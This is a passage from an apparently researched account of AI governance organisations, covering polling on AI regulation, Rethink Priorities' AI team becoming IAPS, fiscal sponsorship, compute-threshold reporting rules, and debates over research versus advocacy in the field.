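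Independent polls showed the same general direction of opinion as AIPI's. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 55% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, almost the same as AIPI's 56% for an AI regulator. AI Impacts reviewed about 28 surveys from 2023 and concluded that most people preferred slowing AI to accelerating it, and that Democrats and Republicans supported regulation to a similar degree. The University of Maryland (2025) found that people were receptive to the counterargument that regulation harms innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress.

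Critics of advocacy polling can reply that respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a proposal. In 2023 fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. Fox News asked voters that spring how much 16 issues concerned them, and AI ranked 13th. Only 4% of respondents told Rethink Priorities that AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. A politician may lose no votes by ignoring a weakly held opinion, even if many voters share it.

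An advocate who commissions a poll also chooses the options it offers. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reported that voters in its September 2023 poll preferred addressing "powerful unknown threats" to addressing "weaker known near term threats", by 46% to 22%. This choice was close to the dispute between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms such as discrimination. If the question used the same adjectives as the press release, its wording assumed the first group's main claim, that catastrophic threats were the larger ones, and few critics such as Raji would have called present harms weaker.

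People tend to leave out a poll question's wording when they repeat the result. In June 2024 AIPI asked voters to choose between racing to build very powerful AI first and a "careful controlled approach", which would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Time reported that 75% of voters in each party preferred the careful approach, and explained what it involved. Two years later Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, cited the poll as proof that Americans "overwhelmingly reject" competition with China as a reason to leave AI unregulated. But a voter could want to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and still oppose most regulation.

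Groups with other priorities use the same technique. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about the speed of AI development before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as fast as possible rose 14 points, but only to 33%.

AIPI's first poll was good evidence that few voters wanted AI development to speed up and that most would accept regulation, but it was weak evidence of support for any particular law, because most voters had never had to think about licences or audits for AI models before a pollster described them.

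### Independent polls in 2025 and 2026

Later polls by news organisations and universities found similar majorities when they asked similar questions. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a choice between developing AI slowly to get it right and developing it quickly despite mistakes. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), for Fox News, describes a choice between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Two polls in 2026 offered a middle answer instead. YouGov (2026) conducted one for *The Economist*. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted the other, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

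| Poll | Slower, more careful or "too fast" | Middle answer | Faster or "too slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | 72% | Not offered | 12% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | 77% | Not offered | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% | Not offered | About 20% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
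| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Polls without a middle answer have found large majorities for caution since 2023. By 2026, a majority favoured caution even when people could say that the pace was about right. The rise from 33% is not an exact measure of change, because thinking that AI is moving too fast is not quite the same as wanting someone to slow it down. Another poll that September found that only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026).

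Concern also did not rise steadily. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes towards AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026. In AIPI's polls, the share of voters who were more concerned than excited was 62% in the first poll and 56% in June 2026, although AIPI had by then changed its panel and was surveying likely voters.

AIPI had also begun to test the wording of its poll questions. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 people and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The standards option named bioweapons and loss of human control as dangers that companies would have to prevent, which probably raised support for it.

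In the same survey, support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's depended on the alternative offered. It was 63% when the only other choice was no regulation, but 21% when the other choice was mandatory standards. Campaigners for and against a ban could therefore both quote AIPI accurately. AIPI itself concluded that most voters wanted safeguards rather than a ban or unregulated development. It now describes its purpose as informing policymakers, the media and the public, and no longer mentions pressure.

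AI has become much more prominent in politics since 2023. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% more about AI agents acting on their own.

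These answers show wider concern, but they do not measure how AI ranks against the cost of living or immigration for voters. AI also still divided the parties less than most issues did. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling it, and Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center saw an opportunity for whichever party could convince voters that it had the right approach.

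## Rethink Priorities' AI team becomes IAPS, 2021–2023

The AI team at Rethink Priorities, the charity that sponsored Epoch, began by advising donors and turned to advising governments in 2023. That year the team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), with its own agenda, but it remained legally part of the charity.

### Research for funders

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 to compare ways of doing good. Its subjects included farmed animals, nuclear winter and how to weigh the interests of different species. In November 2021, while launching an AI governance programme, it described its audience as funders and other decision-makers in effective altruism.

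In July 2021 Open Philanthropy contracted Rethink Priorities for research it thought might inform its own grants on AI policy. The contract, which Luke Muehlhauser handled, was eventually worth $612,185. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,728,319 over two years to expand the work.

Rethink Priorities had 28 staff at the end of 2021, when it was starting to build up its AI team, and 58 a year later. A 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, names Michael Aird and Amanda El-Dakhakhni as the team's leaders. Aird had studied nuclear risk at Rethink Priorities and long-term strategy at FHI, among other places. El-Dakhakhni, a lawyer, had worked in the Senate and the White House and advised technology companies, including Uber.

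Open Philanthropy commissioned one of the team's early projects, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. It covered "theories of victory" (broad accounts of how the world might avoid an AI catastrophe) and intermediate goals that might help bring this about. The team hoped the results would help readers such as funders, researchers, field-builders and policymakers see more options and decide how much effort each deserved. People could request a summary of the results but had to follow rules about sharing it.

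This was strategy research in Clarke's sense. It could help Muehlhauser choose what to fund, but an official drafting a regulation would have found little in it to use.

### The turn to briefings

By June 2023 the team had 11 staff and focused mainly on short papers and briefings that it could produce quickly, many of them private. It still wrote some longer reports, but now tried to split large projects into smaller ones and give each researcher one major task at a time.

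Aird explained that governments and the public had become far more interested in AI than the team had expected, so major new laws looked more achievable. Events were also moving so fast that strategic studies went out of date sooner. The team therefore planned to focus more on governments and somewhat less on companies. It would also spend more time arguing for particular proposals, though still less than on working out which were best.

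It chose four areas. The table shows what each group was doing in mid-2023 and some of its work by the end of the year, according to the charity's tax filing, which Impala's *Rethink Priorities* reproduces.

| Area | Researchers | Plans in mid-2023 | Work by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 | Study how American export controls affected China's access to AI chips, and whether features built into chips could help to enforce rules | A report on chip smuggling, and a paper with CNAS on using such features for national security |
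| China | 1 | Study the prospects for safety agreements between countries and for unofficial talks between experts | A report with GovAI on international AI safety dialogues |
| Company governance | 3 | Recommend safety measures, with easier versions to adopt at once and stricter ones for later | Guidance on dealing with dangers found after a model's release, and work with GovAI on the risks of releasing models openly |
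| US regulation | 3 | Advise think tanks and officials who had better connections in Washington | Studies of regulation and risk management in other industries |

Most of these groups had started work only that spring. The US regulation group planned to spend its first three months supporting other people's contacts with policymakers, because those people had more credibility in Washington than a little-known charity.

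The work on chip smuggling shows how the team's output had changed. Erich Grunewald, a research assistant, was studying whether the October 2022 export controls had kept advanced chips from Chinese developers. That depended partly on how many chips China could make and how many it could smuggle in. Rethink Priorities published a report on smuggling later in 2023, and The Times covered it prominently. According to the tax filing, senior American policymakers took an interest. The compute researchers were asked for briefings and presented their work at roundtables that CNAS co-hosted.

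The survey had helped a funder choose among goals. The smuggling briefings treated the goal of keeping advanced chips from China as settled, and gave officials evidence about whether an existing rule was achieving it.

### A new name inside the same charity

Rethink Priorities launched IAPS between June and mid-November 2023. *Rethink Priorities’ 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*, which Kieran Greig posted on 15 November (kierangreig, 2023), listed the launch among the year's highlights. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* gave its mission as reducing the risks of advanced AI and named three teams, working on regulation, compute, and China and international governance. It named no team for company governance, although that was listed in the tax filing as one of the four areas for 2023.

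Rethink Priorities said the staff were working under a "new banner" better placed to have the impact it wanted. In June the team had already decided it needed to be better known outside its usual network. A separate name probably helped, since an official who looked up Rethink Priorities would also have found its research on shrimp and insects.

IAPS separated only partly from Rethink Priorities. On its *Governance* page, IAPS described itself as a fiscally sponsored project accountable to the board of Rethink Priorities, whose operations department handled its administration. Wildeford co-founded IAPS while he was co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities. GovAI, by contrast, separated completely from its sponsor in 2024.

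This arrangement was still in place in 2026. According to a January job advertisement, IAPS's *Finance Manager* (2026), IAPS planned to leave that summer and set up legal entities in the United States and Britain. It expected to have an annual budget of about $10 million and about 50 staff by the end of the year. Rethink Priorities had spent only about $1.5 million on IAPS in 2023. The expected budget was also larger than the charity's own core budget for 2026, which was $7.5 million, excluding IAPS and the groups the charity sponsored.

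In June 2026 the IAPS website still described IAPS as a sponsored project, and it is unclear whether it left on schedule. Rethink Priorities said that both organisations expected to achieve more separately, partly because they needed different kinds of administrative support. Rethink Priorities also planned a new AI Strategy team to work on questions outside Washington policy and help new organisations start.

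### The Special Projects team

Rethink Priorities also lent its legal status to groups run by outsiders. In July 2022 it set up a Special Projects team to sponsor outside founders for a fee and to help the charity's own staff launch projects that would eventually close or become independent. It said at the time that it was especially interested in very large projects to protect the long-term future.

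By the end of 2023 the team had the equivalent of five full-time staff and sponsored seven groups. They included Epoch and the evaluator Apollo Research, as well as the Existential Risk Alliance, which ran an eight-week research fellowship in Cambridge, and the Insect Institute, which studied the use of insects for food and animal feed.

Founders who had or expected funding first filled in a five-to-ten-minute form. If Rethink Priorities accepted them, they signed an agreement to follow its employment practices, including its rules on harassment and conflicts of interest. The charity could then receive tax-exempt grants for the project, hire people through its American or British entities, run the payroll and apply for visas. The founders decided what work to do, and the charity oversaw their spending.

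In its first 18 months, the team supported 12 projects. It helped 71 people start work at the sponsored groups, recruiting 42 of them itself, and handled 20 visa applications.

### One charity behind several groups

The main benefit of sponsorship was speed. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* quotes Chris Akin, Apollo's chief operating officer, as saying that it let Apollo launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own". Within months of its founding, Apollo was a partner of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Jaime Sevilla said the team had saved Epoch hundreds of hours. Rethink Priorities published these comments to attract new projects, so they are not neutral evidence. Still, a research group with a handful of staff would have struggled to handle recruitment, payroll and visas in several countries by itself.

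Sharing a charity also exposed IAPS to other projects' legal and financial problems. If one project broke the law or ran up debts, Rethink Priorities could be liable, which could disrupt everyone else's payroll. GovAI had faced a similar risk when FTX collapsed. The sponsored projects also shared one lobbying allowance, so heavy lobbying by one would have left less for IAPS.

Conflicts of interest were harder to see. IAPS studied rules for AI companies, and a rule requiring outside testing could bring business to evaluators such as Apollo. Rethink Priorities' board was responsible for both IAPS and Apollo. IAPS refused corporate money, but the charity's other projects did not have to. Apollo, which the charity still sponsored in 2025, favoured paid evaluations.

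New groups had other sponsors to choose from. Rethink Charity, a separate organisation, closed its own sponsorship service in 2022 because it thought others could do the job as well or better for a similar price. The time saved by having a sponsor was probably worth the shared risk for a new group that might not last. An institute that expected to have 50 staff and could afford its own finance manager had much less reason to stay with one.

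### Grants and the rule on corporate money

Open Philanthropy continued to fund much of the team's work after the name change. It recommended $2,916,898 for IAPS in January 2024 and another $828,049 that April. Both grants were for salaries and other running costs, including training researchers. Together they were about two and a half times IAPS's 2023 costs, and they brought Open Philanthropy's known support for the team since 2021 to about $7.1 million.

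IAPS does not accept money from for-profit organisations, or any funding it believes might compromise its independence. It originally said that all its money came from nonprofit foundations and individual donors. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, checked in March 2026, also lists "allied governments" among IAPS's funders but does not name them. It would be useful to know which governments these are, because IAPS briefs American officials on export controls that affect the chip industries of some American allies.

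The rule also allows indirect ties to companies. Two of the institute's listed funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, get money from investors in Anthropic. Unlike METR's rule, the IAPS rule does not mention gifts from AI companies' employees, so IAPS has to decide for itself whether to accept them.

### The move towards Washington

In 2025 Jenny Marron, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, became executive director. In *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*, IAPS also announced that Wildeford would become chief strategy officer and El-Dakhakhni would lead work on compute. Aird had left, and GovAI later listed him as head of talent at RAND.

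At its launch, IAPS aimed to reduce the risks of advanced AI. By 2026 it described its purpose as helping policymakers and industry leaders "protect innovation while navigating high-magnitude risks and opportunities", with an emphasis on national security. Catastrophic risk is still central to its work. In a September 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, IAPS asked for people who could reason about dangers such as loss of control, and valued knowledge of frontier AI governance and safety above a background in national security.

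IAPS now works in three areas: frontier security, compute policy and international strategy. Its researchers still write long studies, including eight major reports in 2025, as well as quick responses to officials' requests. They also lead briefings on their own subjects. A policy director in Washington builds relationships with Congress and federal agencies and approves sensitive documents (IAPS's *Policy Director*).

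The work on chips has gone furthest towards legislation. IAPS reported that two bills in 2025 drew on its research. The Chip Security Act used its work on location verification, which helps the seller or the government tell whether a chip has been smuggled abroad. The other bill, known as Stop Stealing Our Chips, included its idea of a programme for whistleblowers who report breaches of the export controls. This is the institute's own account, but a specific mechanism in a bill is easier to trace to a think tank than a general call for safety.

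Some of IAPS's work addresses decisions that are only weeks away. *After Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026), published on 14 May 2026 while the White House was considering executive action, proposed responses to the national security risks of frontier AI. Trump signed his order on advanced AI 19 days later. The timing shows that the paper was meant for the White House, but not whether anyone there used it.

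IAPS now also trains people through its AI Policy Fellowship. In 2025 it chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants, and for spring 2027 it planned to take up to 45. Fellows spend two weeks in Washington, then ten weeks working with a mentor on a research paper or practical work such as running a policy workshop. Full-time fellows receive $18,000, or $24,000 if senior, and those based in Washington or London get another $3,000 (IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*). One former fellow, Sumaya Nur Adan, co-founded the Centre for AI Security and Access, which then became a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities.

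Many staff still work remotely. Staff in Washington or San Francisco earn 10% more than the base rate, and those in London earn 5% more. By August 2026 IAPS had a new 45-seat office in Dupont Circle, in central Washington. In a job advertisement, *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*, IAPS sought people to run workshops for congressional staff and bring AI researchers from the Bay Area together with policymakers. It planned to expand its programmes team from four people to about ten by the end of the year, and to start at least two new programmes of its own.

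## How research and lobbying were divided by the end of 2023

By December 2023, a few specialised groups did most of the lobbying, as US tax law defines it. Think tanks still combined research with most other advocacy, especially advising officials privately.

The table uses Clarke's stages and adds rows for kinds of work that gained specialists after 2020. An organisation appears in every row where it did substantial work.

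| Stage | 2020 | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and tactics research | FHI, GovAI, CSER, CSET, staff at OpenAI and DeepMind | FHI, GovAI, CSER, CSET, RAND, IAPS, company staff |
| Data on AI trends | AI Impacts, single studies by company researchers | Epoch, AI Impacts |
| Model evaluation | No specialised group | ARC Evals (METR from December), Apollo Research, Britain's AI Safety Institute |
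| Policy development | GovAI, CSER, FLI, CSET | GovAI, CLTR, CSET, RAND, IAPS, FLI, CAIP |
| Private advice to officials | GovAI, CSER, FLI, CSET | GovAI, CLTR, CSET, RAND, IAPS |
| Lobbying legislators | No specialised group | CAIP, CAIS Action Fund |
| Public campaigns and polls | FLI | FLI, CAIS, PauseAI, Control AI, AIPI |
| Implementation | Staff at OpenAI and DeepMind | Company staff, Britain's AI Safety Institute |
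| Field-building | FHI, GovAI | GovAI, Horizon, RAND, CAIS |

By the end of 2023, some groups had come to specialise in data, model evaluation, lobbying or polling, for different practical reasons. Evaluators needed engineers and confidential access to models. Epoch wanted people who disagreed about policy to trust the same figures. A charity that planned to lobby heavily needed a second legal entity.

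GovAI, CSET, RAND and IAPS each continued to combine research, policy development and private advice, while CLTR combined policy development with private advice. GovAI had expected to rely on others for advocacy, but officials who find a paper useful often want to talk to the person who wrote it. The lobbying groups, which spent only about $200,000 in late 2023, were also too small to take over this work.

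Some people crossed the boundaries on their own initiative. *Yanni Kyriacos's Shortform*, a thread on the EA Forum, quotes Akash, who sent a mass email to congressional technology staff while working at CAIS. The email mentioned CAIS and his work on a response to a Commerce Department inquiry, and many staff agreed to meet him. CAIS knew about the meetings but had not told him to hold them. As with Alstott's licensing plan, it is hard to say whether this was advocacy by an organisation or by one of its employees.

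### One proposal, from research to adoption

By October 2023, the idea that developers should report very large training runs to the government had gone through every stage. In January 2022, Clarke listed government monitoring of AI development as an example of policy work. That August, GovAI asked whether compute could help governments monitor what AI systems can do.

A reporting rule needs a measure that a developer can calculate before training starts. Test results come too late, but a developer that has chosen the size of its model and training dataset can use Epoch's formula to estimate the training compute. Epoch's database also shows roughly how many models a given compute threshold would cover.

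*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed that governments create a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and a way to enforce the standards, which might include licences.

They gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other AI: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. Because of the first reason, the proposal covered models that *could* be dangerous. A regulator that had to wait for proof of danger might learn about a model only after the company had released it.

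Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained on more than "some very large amount" of compute. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise to use in regulation, and that a developer could also build a frontier model with better data or algorithms.

Advocates had already taken up related ideas. FLI's letter in March called for tracking large pools of computing power, and Alstott was showing congressional staff his licensing plan in April. By September he was suggesting to the Senate a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the compute used for GPT-3. Biden's executive order of 30 October adopted a reporting rule with the same threshold.

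Some researchers had ties to more than one organisation. Heim belonged to both Epoch and GovAI's Policy Team, and Anderljung was affiliated with both GovAI and CNAS. The same people could therefore work on the data, the proposal and the advice to officials, rather than each organisation finishing its part and passing the idea to the next. The public record does not show which of these people, if any, persuaded the White House.

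The rule lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked the order. Jason Green-Lowe of CAIP thought it had not been worth it. In the comments on his 2025 essay *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, he pointed out that a company could have reported that its model seemed risky and then released it anyway. He also thought it careless to rely on an order that only one party supported, because stronger laws would need votes from both.

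A commenter replied that the order had drawn attention to companies' internal safety tests and made it more normal to propose regulating training as well as release. A company that has to report bad results also has a reason to avoid them. The order's revocation supports Green-Lowe's political point, but Republican opposition to the subject was not permanent, and by 2026 the Trump administration was expanding voluntary oversight of frontier models.

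Compute thresholds have lasted longer than the order. SB 1047 used the same threshold as the order, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Some people told CAIP that such numbers would soon be out of date. Its model bill therefore included an Office of Standards to revise them and a way for citizens to ask the agency to act on new threats.

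### Who wrote "Frontier AI Regulation"

The table below groups the paper's 24 authors by type of employer. Some had several affiliations, so it counts anyone with a post at an AI company under AI companies, and anyone else with posts at both a think tank and a university under think tanks.

| Employer | Authors | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 8 | OpenAI (4), Google DeepMind (2), Microsoft, Cohere's research lab |
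| Think tanks and other nonprofits | 10 | GovAI (4), CNAS, CLTR, the Collective Intelligence Project and three others |
| Universities only | 4 | Harvard (2), Cambridge, Toronto |
| Law firm | 2 | Akin Gump |

One of the Harvard authors had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI, so nine of the 24 authors had a paid connection to an AI company. The companies had a larger role in writing the paper than that share suggests. The paper credits three people with writing, research and setting its direction, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, were at OpenAI. The third was Anderljung.

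Several company authors had come from the think tanks. O'Keefe, Barnhart and Miles Brundage had all belonged to GovAI, and Leung had sat on CLTR's board.

The 35 people thanked for comments included Dafoe, Garfinkel, Heim, Toner and Scharre, along with Muehlhauser and Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They also included Hadrien Pouget, one of the first fellows in the programme that became Horizon.

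*From Principles to Rules* (2024) shows how this closeness can make a proposal look more widely supported than it is. For an overview of possible requirements on developers, it refers readers to "Frontier AI Regulation" and to an article by Helen Toner and Tim Fist that CSET published in October 2023. But Fist was also an author of the first paper, and Toner had commented on it.

The company authors knew how developers train and release models, which a think tank would have struggled to learn otherwise. They also helped describe rules that their own employers might have to follow. No author listed a trade union, consumer group or civil rights organisation as an employer. The paper states that its authors did not necessarily agree with every claim, and that harms from existing AI systems needed urgent attention.

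Nevertheless, the paper is hard to read as a plan by the companies to protect themselves, because Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation would probably be insufficient and considered letting a regulator punish companies that broke the rules. A company's policy researchers do not necessarily decide what its lobbyists ask for, and OpenAI and Google later opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed several of the duties the paper discussed.

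### How many people worked in the field

Nobody seems to have published a count for the end of 2023, but estimates exist for 2022 and 2025. Clarke guessed that about 60 people were working on AI governance in January 2022, counting only those who did so because of its very long-term effects. Using a broader definition that year, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 300 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy.

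In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese raised these estimates to about 600 and 500. He listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and made what he called "an intuitive guess" for each.

His totals are useful, but they cannot show exactly when the field grew. His 2025 model uses an organisation's present number of staff for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. The non-technical total rises faster around 2023 because many organisations were founded then, regardless of when they hired their staff.

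Part of the increase since 2022 also comes from better counting. One commenter noticed that McAleese's estimate of technical researchers in 2016 had gone from under 50 to over 100 between the two analyses. If he was missing people at the same rate in 2025, the true number for that year would be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate. Another commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it omitted dozens of organisations.

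Even if McAleese missed half of the non-technical workers in 2022 and none in 2025, their number still grew two and a half times. He also found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, though many of them may have no particular concern about catastrophe.

### The claim that there was too much research

Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that the field had far too many researchers relative to advocates. He counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He wanted the field to move as many researchers as possible into advocacy.

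Green-Lowe reasoned that research helps only if somebody uses it. On a building site with 1,000 workers, one surveyor can make everyone more productive, but if there are only two workers, it would be foolish for one of them to do nothing but survey. He thought most AI governance papers were several steps away from changing what companies do. A general study might help someone criticise a proposal, which might help someone else draft a bill, but the bill has no effect unless an advocate persuades a politician to support it.

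His own meetings had convinced him that politicians needed basic information more than new research. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, a congressman's district staffer asked him for material explaining what a data centre was.

Green-Lowe's arithmetic is correct, but the ratio of researchers to advocates depends on whom he counted. He left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. If all ten count as advocates, the ratio falls to 3.1. He also left out Epoch's 22 staff and 64 researchers at three British groups, including GovAI and Apollo. Adding these 86 people but not CAIP's staff raises the ratio to 5.2, though much of Apollo's work is technical.

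More seriously, he classified people mainly by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, even at a Washington think tank where briefing officials is part of the job. He tried to allow for this by assuming researchers spent 10% of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as professional advocates. That gave about 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

If researchers instead spent a third of their time on advocacy and were just as good at it, the split would be almost equal, at 135 to 123. Nobody has published figures on how researchers spend their time. Green-Lowe also kept his list of names private, so outsiders cannot check his classifications.

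Green-Lowe counted workers, and grants are harder to sort into his categories. None of the about $70 million in grants from 2021 to 2023 whose donors and amounts are public went to a specialised lobbying group, which supports his complaint. But Open Philanthropy funded some advocacy. It recommended $3 million to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which combines "issue promotion" with research and education, and $636,000 to the Tony Blair Institute for papers, roundtables and policy briefings on AI. Neither grant fits neatly into one category.

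*A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that funding was high relative to the number of publications in governance, and low in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. That fits a field in which much of the money for "research" organisations paid for training, advice and other work that does not produce papers.

Green-Lowe also made a cost-benefit argument for starting advocacy at once. He estimated that CAIP's proposals would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. Suppose they gave a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is worth $1 million. The expected benefit would be

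0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion.

The costs hardly affect the result, which depends on the assumption that the law would reduce the risk. If the law were equally likely to increase the risk by 0.1%, perhaps by helping less careful developers abroad, the expected benefit would be zero. Muehlhauser had been cautious in 2020 because of this uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm.

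Green-Lowe thought such caution was out of date by 2025. He argued that researchers understood well enough why AI systems might seek power, and that requiring a second opinion before the release of a billion-dollar model was very unlikely to make things worse. This argument is persuasive for audits and whistleblower protection, but less so for a strict permit system, which could have larger side effects.

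One commenter pointed out that researchers and advocates usually have different talents. He was thinking of technical researchers, whom Green-Lowe did not want to move into advocacy, but the point still applies to Green-Lowe's plan, because Green-Lowe had written that good advocates tend to be extroverts and that people who choose research seldom have the right traits. Some researchers could retrain, but hiring people with political experience would probably be quicker.

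Another commenter thought advocacy had already done damage, because the movement's work with the Biden administration had turned many Republicans against AI safety. Green-Lowe answered that Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for the Trump administration to take a position. He believed advocates could avoid most of the danger by getting support from both parties before promoting a bill.

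The nuclear case that Open Philanthropy took as a model gives some support to both sides, because the research and someone who could bring senators together to hear it were both essential. Muehlhauser quotes Nunn's recollection that the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. They heard its findings at a meeting that the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged.

More people in the field now share Green-Lowe's view. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by a think tank head, cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. The author, who admits an interest in the matter, wants the field to judge governance work by how many minds it changes. The survey does not settle how to balance research and advocacy, because much of the research Green-Lowe criticised also counts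 as policy or governance.

### Whether the organisations were really separate

Organisations had good reasons to separate research from lobbying. Legislators may trust a study more if its author is not also asking for their vote. A separate lobbying arm protects a charity's tax status. Full-time lobbyists also get more practice than researchers who visit Washington a few times a year, and can justify paying for an office near Congress and a database of congressional staff.

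These benefits are greatest if the organisations also think independently, and critics doubted that they did. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They study four activities that hold it together: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The community's members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so it can influence debates about AI from all three.

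One account describes a student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, chooses a career through the community's forums and goes to work on language models at a technology company. Someone with that history may bring the same assumptions to a think tank, a company or a government office, and employing researchers and lobbyists separately would do little to change this.

The study explains how such a community keeps going, but it does not compare it in depth with others, such as AI ethics researchers. The evidence does not show that AI safety is unusually uniform. Economists and arms control experts also share methods, attend the same conferences and move between government and think tanks. A Princeton CITP page describes further work by Ahmed and her colleagues on people who specialise in alignment.

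In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji said the network was better coordinated than its critics because its members were "so homogenous in their ideology". Suresh Venkatasubramanian compared it to the network that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington. A CSET spokeswoman replied that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI was already causing.

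Green-Lowe supported the movement but supplied some evidence for the critics. He kept his list of organisations private partly because some of them seemed to him to focus on catastrophic risk but tried hard to look like mainstream think tanks with broad interests. He thought this was a mistake, because officials who believed the image would have no special reason to call those groups in an AI emergency, and officials who saw through it would have a reason to distrust them.

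The close ties can also weaken the checks that separate organisations are supposed to provide. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample was very small, Navaie did the coding alone, and the papers were technical, not policy reports. But a policy proposal is even harder to replicate than an experiment, so its reviewers matter more. The reviewers of "Frontier AI Regulation" included many of its authors' past colleagues and funders.

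People outside the community have had little say in some of its most successful ideas. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that responsible scaling policies came from "internal design rather than democratic deliberation or community consultation". Companies adopted them without needing a legislature's approval.

The separation between research and lobbying was more than formal. Open Philanthropy, the network's main funder, turned down CAIP, which was lobbying for the strictest rules. It would presumably have supported CAIP if one group of people had been directing the whole network. The organisations also disagreed in public about licensing, pauses and public computing power.

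Research and lobbying groups differed in their daily work, their legal duties and many of their policy recommendations, but overlapped much more in where they recruited, whom they asked for comments and who funded them. Their funding began to change around 2023, when, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government money overtook philanthropy as the field's main source of funding. Much of the government money went to technical work, so the policy groups gained less independence from their old donors than the evaluators did.
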